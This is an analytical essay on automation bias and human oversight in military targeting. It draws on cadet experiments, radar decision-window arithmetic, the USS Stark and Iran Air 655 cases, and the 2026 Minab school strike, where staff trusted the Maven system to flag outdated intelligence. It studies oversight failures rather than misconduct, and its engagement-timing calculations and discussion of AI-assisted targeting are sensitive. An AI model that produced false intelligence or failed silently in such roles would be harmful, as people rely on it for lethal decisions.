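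That finding counts against the common assumption that soldiers will automatically approve whatever a computer recommends. But comparing a machine with a human adviser shows which one people prefer, with little evidence of whether they follow either as much as they should. A soldier who approves nine in ten bad recommendations from an analyst and eight in ten from a computer prefers the analyst, but relies far too much on both. Wanting stronger evidence from a machine before killing civilians also isn't necessarily aversion to machines, if the soldier has less reason to believe the machine.

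Senior officers report similar reservations. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the Army was using in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions randomly varied the technology's accuracy, autonomy, effect on civilians and six other features. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust was 0.11 higher for the most precise systems than for moderately precise ones, and 0.09 lower for full autonomy than for a mixture of human and machine control. The highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31, although the size of that effect depends partly on how many deaths the scenarios included.

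Lushenko collected officers' ratings, however, and did not observe their behavior. An officer who rates a fully autonomous weapon poorly in a classroom may leave it switched on when missiles are coming, because switching it off would be worse. Lushenko notes that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) recorded decisions to shoot in an Australian experiment, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. Officer cadets played the gunner of a remotely operated weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In each film clip, a stranger produced either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera, and the cadet either clicked a mouse to shoot or let the clip run out. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, which could be right or wrong,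 and others carried none. The labels made no significant difference among the first 54 cadets. The researchers suspected that the pictures were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, and the labels still made no significant difference.

With so few participants, especially in the second round, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The cadets' estimated error rates are more striking. When the stranger wore military clothing and the label was wrong, cadets decided correctly about 94% of the time if the object was a rifle, but if it was an unusually shaped camera, they shot the person about 68% of the time, and about 80% of the time in the blurred clips. Accurate labels did not measurably reduce these wrong shots. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues infer from another breakdown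 of the results that cadets hesitated to pull the trigger, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates.

So a correct machine label may not prevent a wrong shot when an operator trusts their own eyes. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also found that most cadets felt they had decided correctly even when they had not, and that they were more confident in their decisions on the blurred clips than on the clear ones. An operator's confidence would therefore have been a poor guide to when to reconsider the label.

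### Fast advice and short deadlines

In the aircraft task, people commit to an answer before they receive any advice, but on a warship's display the label may appear together with the track. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to the warship's. Seventeen people watched the ground through a virtual-reality headset, as if from a drone in poor visibility. When an object came into view, a marker appeared over it, red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. Participants knew that the AI made mistakes, and they had 2.5 seconds to decide for themselves.

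The AI was fast but less accurate in some blocks, and slower but more accurate in others. When its advice was right, participants were correct 87.1% of the time with the fast version and 90.3% with the slow one. When the advice was wrong, those figures fell to 50.2% and 61.1%.

Baker and colleagues call the response to the fast AI "blind compliance", but the numbers are less extreme. With only two possible answers, a person who always followed wrong advice would never be correct. Participants who were correct half the time followed that advice at most half the time.

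They attribute the difference between the two versions to timing, on the theory that a delay lets people form their own impression before the machine gives its advice. The experiment cannot establish this, because speed and accuracy changed together. There is some reason to think the delay helped, since people would normally be expected to follow a more accurate system's mistakes more readily, and here they followed them less. But the experiment had 17 participants and no slow, inaccurate version for comparison, so the result is suggestive at most.

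The effect of a shorter deadline is also unclear. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds both gave people less time and completely hid a feature, and it is reasonable to rely on advice when the picture no longer contains the answer. Neither experiment isolates the effect of having less time with the same evidence.

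The drone task also shows why adding people may not help. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, individuals in poor visibility were correct 43.5% of the time when the AI was wrong. The researchers then combined the recorded answers by computer into majority votes of eight, which were correct 42.6% of the time when the AI was wrong and 99% when it was right. Voting corrects mistakes scattered among a few members, but fails when the same wrong cue has misled most of them. A second officer looking at the same label is therefore not an independent check on it. The simulated voters never spoke to one another, however, so a real crew might do better if one member had a reason to object and said so.

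### Why steady accuracy can leave more errors unnoticed

In a 2016 review quoted by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera report that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low.

The usual explanation is complacency. An operator who checks hundreds of labels from a steadily accurate system and finds nothing wrong may begin to check less often or less carefully. When a system has periods of poor accuracy, some checks find mistakes, which gives the operator a reason to keep checking.

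The effect can cancel out an improvement in the machine. If a system labels *N* tracks, gets a fraction *e* of them wrong, and the crew properly checks a fraction *c*, the number of errors that nobody notices is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose an old system gets 5% of 1,000 labels wrong and the crew checks 90% of them, so five of the 50 errors go unnoticed. A new system gets only 1% wrong, but the crew comes to trust it and checks only 20%, so eight of the ten errors go unnoticed. The new system leaves fewer unnoticed errors only if the crew checks more than half of its labels.

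These invented figures are not a reason to choose a less accurate machine. A crew that checked nothing would let through 50 errors with the old system and ten with the new one, and might spend the time saved on a real threat. The finding that Kahn and colleagues quote also compares systems that differ in both average accuracy and steadiness, so it does not show that higher accuracy alone makes people careless. But the example does show that we cannot estimate the safety of a crew and its system from the machine's error rate by assuming that people will keep catching the same share of mistakes.

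### From the laboratory to a combat crew

The recent military experiments were very unlikely to produce this loss of vigilance. In the West Point study, the advice was wrong about half the time, and the ten rounds took only a few minutes. A crew may see correct labels for months before a wrong one appears. If that made the crew much less ready than the cadets to question the label, the cadets' 8% would be too low. But a crew has also practised on its own equipment, knows some of its faults and can call an aircraft by radio. The cadets could do none of this because they had only a picture and a sentence of advice. The survey results are not enough to tell which effect would be larger.

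The experiments also do not reproduce how rare attacks are. Participants in an aircraft-identification game expect to meet enemies, while a crew on patrol may have seen thousands of airliners and no missile. The crew therefore has more reason to doubt a label of "hostile", unless it has just been attacked.

The experiments also left out danger and fatigue. Fear might make people follow the machine, but it might equally make them stick to what they already expect to see. Rank could matter as well, because participants answered alone and had nobody to obey, while a junior operator who doubts a label may have to contradict a superior as well as a computer.

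Some of the results depend less on exact rates. A few cadets who scored well in practice still gave up correct answers for wrong advice when the picture in front of them was enough to show the mistake, so selecting capable officers will not eliminate automation bias. The Australian cadets shot people holding cameras while accurate labels were on the screen, so operators will not necessarily use a correct identification from the software. Both failures occurred without danger or fatigue, and there is no obvious reason to expect a tired crew under attack to avoid them.

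Most of the errors in these experiments were in how people responded to a label or recommendation they could see. None of the experiments measured what happens when a system that normally gives warnings does not give one. If software fails to flag a missile, the crew has no advice to accept or reject and must notice the threat unprompted while watching everything else.

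## When the speed of a threat justifies automatic fire

How long a crew has to notice a missile depends partly on the curve of the Earth. Radar waves travel almost straight, so a missile skimming the sea stays hidden until it comes over the horizon. The atmosphere bends the waves down slightly, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is. With heights in metres, the greatest distance in kilometres at which a radar can see the missile is then

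*D* ≈ 4.12(√*a* + √*m*)

where *a* is the height of the antenna and *m* the height of the missile. For an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, *D* is 27.6 kilometres, or about 28. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. One flying at 900 metres per second takes 31.

The crew cannot use all of that time. The radar needs several looks to turn an echo into a firm track, and an interceptor has to meet the missile far enough out that the wreckage does not hit the ship. If the interception has to happen at a distance *r* or more, the decision window is

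*W* = (*D* − *r*)/*v* − *r*/*u* − *t*

where *v* is the missile's speed, *u* the interceptor's average speed and *t* the time needed for tracking. Suppose that tracking takes 8 seconds, and that the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second and must hit the missile at least 3 kilometres away. A crew that wants time for a second shot needs the first interceptor to arrive 8 seconds earlier, which allows 5 seconds to see whether it worked and 3 for the second one's flight.

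| Time available | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From horizon to impact | 92 s | 31 s |
| To decide, with one shot | 71 s | 16 s |
| To decide, with time for a second shot | 61 s | 1 s |

Real windows are shorter than those in the table, because the radar may not detect the missile as soon as it crosses the horizon and the interceptor takes time to launch. A ready crew could still make a sound decision in 71 seconds. In 16 seconds, an officer could approve a shot they were already expecting but could hardly investigate an unknown contact.

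A close-in gun has far less time. The Phalanx fires 3,000 rounds a minute and destroys missiles within about a mile of the ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. The slower missile crosses that mile in 5.4 seconds and the faster one in 1.8, and the gun's shells need some of that time to reach the missile. The gun could fire 50 rounds in each second an operator spends deciding. A vehicle's protection system has even less time. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 250 metres per second arrives in 0.4 seconds, and a person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button when an expected light comes on.

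A force can lengthen some of these windows. A radar on an aircraft at 9,000 metres has a horizon of about 400 kilometres for the same low missile, and the slower missile would take 22 minutes to cover that distance. The true gain is smaller, because a small missile is difficult to pick out against the sea at that range. But a ship sometimes has only seconds because someone decided long before the attack not to provide it with an airborne radar.

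### The argument from speed

The case for automatic fire rests on four premises:

1. A person cannot make a sound decision within the decision window.
2. The system reliably identifies this class of threat in the conditions at hand.
3. People have limited the place, the time and the type of target in advance.
4. Missing the threat would do grave harm.

If all four conditions are true, a commander may let the system fire without anyone approving the individual shot. Lack of time alone is not enough, because if the machine cannot tell a missile from an airliner any better than the crew can, automatic fire only makes the same mistake happen sooner.

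Whether a person has time to judge each target depends on the number of attackers as well as their speed. An officer who needs 15 seconds for each missile can deal with four in a 61-second window. If eight arrive together, either half of them get through or the officer approves firing at them without judging each one. Automatic fire can therefore be justified against a large salvo of slow missiles when it would not be justified against one.

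The case for reliable identification is strongest for missiles already in flight, because very few harmless objects fly five metres above the sea at 300 metres per second, straight towards a warship. A threat can therefore be fast without being ambiguous. An aircraft at 5,000 metres is much harder to classify, and success against sea-skimming missiles is no evidence that a system can do it. Exercises can also mislead, because a perfect score on a range with no friendly traffic shows only that the system hits missiles, not how it treats other objects.

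Even when the system correctly identifies a rocket, the burst of pellets that stops it can injure soldiers or civilians standing beside the vehicle. The crew therefore has to consider where the vehicle is and who is nearby before switching the system on.

The harm from missing a threat depends on what the missile would hit. Losing an uncrewed boat is expensive, but preventing that loss would not normally justify much risk to an airliner. The harm the defence itself could do also matters. Chaff, a cloud of metal strips that draws a missile's radar away from the ship, endangers almost nobody, so a crew can let a computer release it on much weaker evidence than launching an interceptor would require.

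### Deciding in advance

When a weapon fires automatically, an officer has to exercise judgement beforehand, in choosing the mode, zone and conditions for firing. The officer has to predict everything that might meet those conditions, including friendly aircraft nobody has told them about.

An order authorising automatic fire therefore needs more detail than the word "automatic". The invented example below is for a destroyer expecting a missile attack from the west.

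| What the order fixes | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Below 30 metres, faster than 250 m/s, on course to pass within 500 metres of the ship |
| Zone | Western sector only, clear of air routes and the helicopter's return path |
| Time | 20 minutes, after which approval is again necessary |
| Grounds for suspension | A friendly aircraft enters the sector, jamming begins, or the data link fails |
| Limit on firing | Two interceptors at each track before a person reviews the result |
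| Responsibility | A named officer watches and can stop the firing, and everyone on watch knows the mode |

The time limit matters because the risk builds up for as long as automatic mode is on. Suppose 40 friendly flights a day pass through the sector and one in 2,000 meets the firing conditions. The system would be expected to fire on 1.8 friendly aircraft if left in automatic mode for a 90-day patrol, compared with about 0.0003 during a 20-minute raid. The error rate is the same in both cases, so a commander cannot judge whether automatic mode is safe from the system's accuracy alone.

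An officer can also switch to automatic mode too late. Recognising a likely attack in time to give the order may be as difficult as deciding to fire. American policy exempts urgent local defence from its usual senior review, which makes the officer's choice of mode more important. On land, the people who switch on Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles have the same responsibility.

### USS Stark

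On the evening of 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter hit the American frigate USS Stark with two Exocet anti-ship missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Iraq was at war with Iran and apparently attacked the Stark by mistake. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the official inquiry, and the U.S. Navy (2018) has released a redacted version of his report.

Sharp found that the crew fired no weapon and used no countermeasure. The Phalanx gun was in stand-by throughout the attack. Its operator had left for the toilet about 20 minutes earlier, and the weapons control officer's console was empty. A sailor had to go up on deck to arm the chaff launchers, which took about 45 seconds, so they were unarmed until seconds before the first missile hit. The equipment for automatically detecting and tracking aircraft was out of order. One fire-control radar was in stand-by, and the other locked on to the fighter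 only in the minute that the first missile struck.

Other accounts describe the gun differently, but no account puts it in automatic. The ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the crew normally kept it in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. According to a 1988 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the crew switched the gun to standby about a minute before impact. Sharp's inquiry, which took formal testimony, found that nobody had switched it even to manual.

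The crew had more time that evening than the missiles' speed suggests. Brindel knew of the aircraft almost an hour before the attack, and the ship's own radar tracked it for the last 11 minutes. Six minutes before the first hit, a radar operator asked to send it a warning, and the tactical action officer, who was in charge of the ship's weapons, replied "No, wait". Two minutes later the fighter turned towards the ship and nobody noticed. By the time the officer saw the turn, the pilot was launching the first missile.

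The attack on the Stark therefore shows that missing a threat can have grave consequences, but it is poor evidence that a person could not have decided in time. The crew had several minutes to man the consoles, arm the chaff and put the gun in automatic. They may not have known how ready they were supposed to be. The officers on watch believed the ship was at readiness level "white", while Brindel believed it was at "yellow".

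Automatic mode might not have saved the ship. The missiles came in about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the limit of the gun's arc, and the ship never turned to give its weapons a clear shot. The gun had intermittently failed one of its tests, and the crew had not fired it since March. But Sharp concluded that the combat system as a whole, "if properly employed", could have defended the ship without it taking the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

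Brindel's worry about shooting down an innocent aircraft was reasonable. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in nine months, according to the Naval Institute article, and they had never attacked an American warship. But a crew could prepare to fire without much risk of that mistake. Three days earlier, an Iraqi Mirage had approached the destroyer Coontz. When the plane was 39 miles away, the ship's crew asked the pilot to identify himself. They also turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned towards the ship. None of these steps could bring down an innocent aircraft, and the crew could still decide whether to fire later, when they knew more.

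### How much a veto of a few seconds is worth

Defenders of automatic fire can point out that the operator supervising the system still has a veto. To use it, the operator has to notice the alert, recognise the track, think of a reason to stop the shot and press a button. If the system waits five seconds before firing, and noticing the alert and pressing the button take two, the operator has three seconds to recognise the track and think of a reason to stop the shot.

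An officer who is expecting a helicopter to return can stop an attack on it in three seconds, but that is too little time to call an unknown aircraft and wait for an answer. The Stark was first hit about two minutes after its officer noticed the fighter turn. In that time the crew failed to reach the captain by telephone, manned the empty console and sent two radio warnings. Neither warning used the wording their orders required, and neither got a reply.

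The small drone experiment by Baker, Hinton and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since people often went wrong when a fast AI misled them. A navy could test a veto directly by feeding mistakes into a simulator and counting how many the supervising officer stops in time. If the officer stops almost none, the navy should treat the weapon as fully automatic when deciding where and when to allow its use.

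A short veto window is still worth having because it lets an officer act on information the software lacks, and an officer who is too late to stop the first shot may stop the second. But it can also add risk, since a startled officer may veto a correct shot. The veto's value depends on what the officer already knows when the alert sounds, so a good briefing on friendly flights helps a crew more than a larger stop button.

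### The pace of the Iran war

The target of an incoming missile cannot choose how long it has to respond, but an attacker has a great deal of control over its own pace. In the 2026 American campaign against Iran, US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Their commander called this nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The rate averages one target every 86 seconds, which is close to the time a destroyer has to respond to a slow sea-skimming missile. However, planners had more than 86 seconds for each Iranian target, because many people prepared targets in parallel and could start well before the first day.

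The Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed from the Pentagon's Project Maven, helped set this pace. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture. It can then list and rank targets, and propose which unit should strike each one and with what weapon (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Accounts differ on how much of this depended on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (The Decoder) credits Claude with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Claude as a component that scans and summarises documents.

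Maven is a decision-support system, so officers kept the authority to decide. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI had cut the time for some work from hours or days to seconds, and that a human always made the final decision on what to strike and when. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports these remarks alongside experts' doubts about the technology's accuracy.

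### The Minab school strike

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iran says at least 168 people died. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October, so much of what follows comes from officials speaking to reporters.

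The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to an analysis in Just Security, it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, watchtowers came down and the school got public entrances, a painted sports field and pink and blue walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the target data, still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly worked out the coordinates for the strike without checking that label against recent images or intelligence.

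The Decoder, drawing on a *Los Angeles Times* report, says that one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but with a tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its entry. The Decoder also cites a *New York Times* finding that the imagery was seven years old. If these dates are right, even the old images should have shown a school, and newer ones would have helped only if someone had compared them with the label.

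Old target labels become more dangerous as the number of targets grows. Suppose one in 1,000 listed military sites is converted to civilian use each year. Among 1,000 targets left unchecked for ten years, about ten will now be civilian. The chance of error in any single strike is only about 1%, but a force that strikes hundreds of these targets on the first day will probably wrongly target several civilian buildings.

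### Whether AI or people were at fault

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed human error. They said in March that the base had probably been on a target list that analysts had compiled over decades, and that those analysts had missed public information about the school. They thought AI was unlikely to make this mistake, since even a simple internet search could have revealed it.

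Later reporting described a larger role for Maven. Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by EconoTimes, said that Maven's recommendations for the first day had included the site and that some Central Command staff had trusted them too much. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report relaying American coverage, adds that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or identifying flaws in it.

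These accounts are compatible. People created the wrong label and failed to correct it, Maven carried it into a list of recommended targets, and some of the staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was current. They seem to have relied on Maven to warn them about outdated intelligence, which Palantir says was not its job. None of the recent military experiments tested for this kind of silent failure.

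Without Maven, the database would still have been wrong, and an officer working from it by hand could have chosen the same building. Correcting the database would have protected the school with or without AI. This supports Crootof's argument in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that the fault lies in the Pentagon's process for selecting targets. Crootof also argues that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and further, and that putting a human in the loop does not solve the problem, because people defer to machines.

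The Pentagon was cutting the staff who looked for such mistakes while it gained a faster way to make target lists. It had cut its office for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, according to NPR (2026), and an official told NPR that Central Command had one person left on this work. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the Minab site. A separate check on the accuracy of target intelligence was optional, and The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

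### Self-defence and planned attack

Cooper defended speed on the grounds that it let American leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. This has some merit, since striking many air defences at once protects the pilots who follow, and a mobile launcher may move or fire if an attacker waits. When a crew can see a launcher preparing to fire, the enemy's actions limit how long the crew has to decide. The argument has some force then, provided that the crew is looking at the launcher itself and not an old record of where one used to be.

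The school was a fixed building that had been separate from the base for about ten years, so staff could have finished the checks before the war began. Surprise may have been a good reason to hit the base early in the war, but it was no reason to rush them. If checking each target against recent images and public sources had taken 20 minutes, checking 1,000 first-day targets would have taken about 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 people.

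The other premises also fail in the case of the school. A ship's radar measures the missile that the ship is about to shoot at, while the officers who targeted the school relied on a label that nobody had checked against the building. The target list limited the attack to particular places, but the school was one of them. And leaving one building on a naval base standing for another day would have done little harm compared with letting a missile hit a crewed ship, because the attackers could have come back.

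So an argument made for self-defence does not cover a planned attack on a fixed site. The attacker may still have good military reasons for speed, but has to justify it as a choice and account for the checks it left out. Human Rights Watch (2026) makes a similar point in legal terms, arguing that the US military had to take "all feasible precautions" against civilian harm and clearly did not. That standard requires more of an attacker who chooses when to strike, because more precautions are feasible.

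Extra time can let people correct a decision that AI helped to get wrong. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, recounts a CNN report that the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship during the war because an analyst had used AI to produce an "entirely false" intelligence report about its cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error. In missile defence, the system has usually fired by that stage.

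Since the school strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, the system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, but it cannot correct the official databases. The new warnings should catch some outdated target labels. But they also give staff more reason to assume that a target without a warning is sound, so Central Command needs to find out how many bad targets the warnings miss.

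## Why ambiguous cases call for human judgement, and how that judgement fails

Software such as Maven can flag records that contradict each other, but in many engagements the records agree and still don't show what an aircraft is or what its pilot intends to do. People often give this ambiguity as the reason for keeping a person in charge. Whether it is a good reason depends partly on the source of the ambiguity, because more data or faster computing resolves some kinds of doubt but barely reduces others.

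### Four kinds of ambiguity

Sometimes the sensor data is poor. Rain, waves, jamming or distance blur a radar return, and the crew cannot be sure how high an object is or whether it exists. More data helps most in these cases. If each measurement of a target's height has a random error of about 300 metres, the average of nine has an error of about 100, because averaging divides random error by the square root of the number of measurements. Averaging does not remove an error that every measurement shares, such as one caused by a misaligned antenna, so the crew may also need a different kind of sensor.

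A radar can also track an aircraft perfectly without identifying it. IFF replies, flight plans, data links and radio calls may show what it is, and computers can compare them faster than any crew. But much of this evidence depends on the aircraft's cooperation, and an enemy can imitate a harmless flight. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) records that Iranian military aircraft had used every IFF mode and sometimes followed airline routes, and that airliners had changed their codes while crossing the Persian Gulf.

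Even a crew that knows whose aircraft is approaching may not know the pilot's intention. Iraqi flights had been harmless to American warships until one attacked the Stark, so that ship's crew could infer very little from the aircraft's nationality. Software can compare behaviour recorded by sensors, such as a turn towards the ship, with past attacks. This reduces the uncertainty, but a pilot can imitate ordinary traffic or may not have decided yet whether to attack. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the 1988 investigation, wanted Washington to tell Iran that no navy was "capable of assessing the intentions of an aircraft in flight".

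Finally, the situation may be unlike those the engineers built or trained the system for. Fogarty noted that the US Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for the open ocean. In the Gulf, an aircraft could reach a warship within minutes of take-off. Faster computing does not help if the system applies rules meant for a different setting. New data can help, but only after someone has recognised that the situation is new, collected examples and rewritten or retrained the software. During the engagement, software can at most warn that a track resembles nothing it has handled before, so the crew knows to doubt the label but still does not know what the object is.

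### The argument for a human decision

The case for leaving an ambiguous engagement to a person rests on four premises:

1. Facts that the sensors do not supply can change the right decision.
2. People can recognise those facts and use them well.
3. They have time to do so.
4. Someone must answer for the decision.

The premises about context, skill and time all concern accuracy, and they depend on one another because context does not help a crew that misreads it or has no time to consider it. They would no longer support human authority if a machine made fewer mistakes than people in the same ambiguous cases. The demand that someone be accountable does not depend on accuracy, so it could justify human authority even then.

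Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, draws on his own mistake to argue that humans should decide when to fire. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted radio messages suggested that the enemy was closing in. The platoon's snipers reported enemy movement and its machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they wounded two fellow Rangers. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that software that flags contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wants it to inform the decision and never to make it. A soldier who sees a child crouching beside a road can consider whether the child is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, while a computer compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

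The story doesn't fit that conclusion well, because Ramos's experienced soldiers and several sources of information all pointed to the wrong place. People who already expect an enemy in one direction may all see one there.

### What Petrov knew

The usual example of human judgement at its best is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who was on duty in 1983 when a computerised early-warning system reported an American missile launch. He decided not to alert his superiors, and the alarm turned out to be false. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, explains that the system had reported only a few missiles, and Petrov understood that a real American attack would involve a huge number.

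The warning system could detect what looked like launches, but it had no information about how or why anyone would start a nuclear war. Petrov used his knowledge of an attacker's likely intentions to judge whether the launches were real. A country that attacks a nuclear power wants to destroy as many of its missiles as possible at the outset, and a handful of warheads would have left the Soviet Union able to strike back.

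Petrov's inference from the small number of missiles could have been wrong. An accidental launch would also have involved few missiles, and a limited strike on Soviet command posts might have too. In either case, his silence would have concealed a real attack. Kania describes the decision as partly a guess and thinks another officer might well have believed the computer. We cannot tell from one good outcome how often officers in Petrov's position would be right.

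A machine could also have applied Petrov's reasoning, once someone had thought of it. A programmer can write a rule that treats an alarm of only a few missiles as suspect, just as a navy can load airline timetables into a ship's computer. Each such addition reduces the advantage people have in understanding context. Some advantage will remain, because designers can write rules only for what they foresee, and an enemy who learns that a system discounts small attacks can exploit that. Petrov's case therefore supports human authority most strongly in situations that nobody planned for.

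It also helped that Petrov could change his mind. He advised the people who held decision authority and could still have reported an attack if more evidence had arrived, whereas a ship's captain who has fired on an aircraft can seldom undo it.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. It stayed within a civil airway 20 nautical miles wide and climbed steadily towards its assigned height of 14,000 feet.

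The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its captain, Will Rogers, and his crew also had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April, and there had been intelligence warnings of trouble over the American holiday weekend. According to the US Department of Defense, Rogers was also thinking of the attack on the Stark.

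About three minutes after take-off, the crew member in charge of identification reported an IFF reply in a military mode, with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. Another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the ship's large display. The crew sent repeated warnings on the military and civil distress frequencies and got no answer. Fogarty thought the airline pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to be listening. The wording of the warnings also made it hard for pilots to tell which aircraft the ship was calling.

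Rogers told his headquarters that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. When it reached that distance, he waited because the ship had detected no fighter radar. Some time after it came within 15 miles, an operator began to report that it was descending. Rogers decided to fire, and the first missile left the ship when the aircraft was 10 miles away and still climbing.

### Whether Aegis misled the crew

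Accounts of the disaster still contradict each other. Kania writes that Aegis incorrectly identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much to challenge it. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article on military software, describes accurate data shown on a badly designed display. Fogarty's investigators could compare what the crew had reported with the ship's data tapes, which had recorded the track second by second.

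| | Aegis recording | Crew's report |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760 (a mode that civil aircraft use) | Mode II, code 1100 (linked to Iranian F-14s) |
| Height near launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed near launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |

The tapes show that Aegis had the right data and that people decided the aircraft was an F-14. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The "F-14" label on the large display was a crew member's conclusion. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system alone, so the Vincennes is a poor example of automation bias.

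The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists Crowe's first public statements, including that the aircraft was diving and that it was outside its air corridor. The investigation contradicted both.

The equipment did help produce the F-14 label. The identification supervisor read IFF replies from a separate indicator, which picked up replies from a fixed distance until someone changed the setting by hand. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the indicator stayed set to the area near the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so a reply that the supervisor saw while the airliner was selected could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

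Nobody has fully explained the false reports of a descent. Medical advisers to the investigation thought that stress had led the operator to fit what he saw to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfilment". Fogarty also thought the operator might have confused the aircraft's distance, which was falling, with its height. *Machine Failing* sets out a later theory about track numbers. Aegis had first labelled the airliner 4474 and then changed this to 4131, and the old number passed to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked for 4474 would have seen the American aircraft descending.

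Fogarty found that the airliner's new number never referred to two aircraft on the data link. But his timeline shows that about two minutes before the airliner was hit, an operator called up track number 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 that the crew reported for the airliner. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that the figures influenced anyone.

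*Machine Failing* traces the problem to the 1970s, when Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA, pressed for an indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Aegis went to sea without one, so operators had to compare altitudes taken at different times, often in their heads. After the disaster, Crowe asked the Navy to consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large display. The lack of an indicator made a mistake more likely, but it can't fully explain the error, because the crew had reported the altitude correctly until the aircraft was about 15 miles away.

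### Three minutes and forty seconds

Rogers had known about the aircraft for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. The pilot was not listening and no American fighter was close enough to look at the aircraft, but there was time for someone to read its height twice. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, noted that the officer advising Rogers on air threats had its altitude on the console in front of him and did not check it. The officer testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, and that the data had meant nothing to him.

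The crew was shorter of attention than of time. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and the crew was turning the ship hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks. The air-threat adviser also had to relay reports to headquarters by radio. During this, someone jumped up and told Rogers that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

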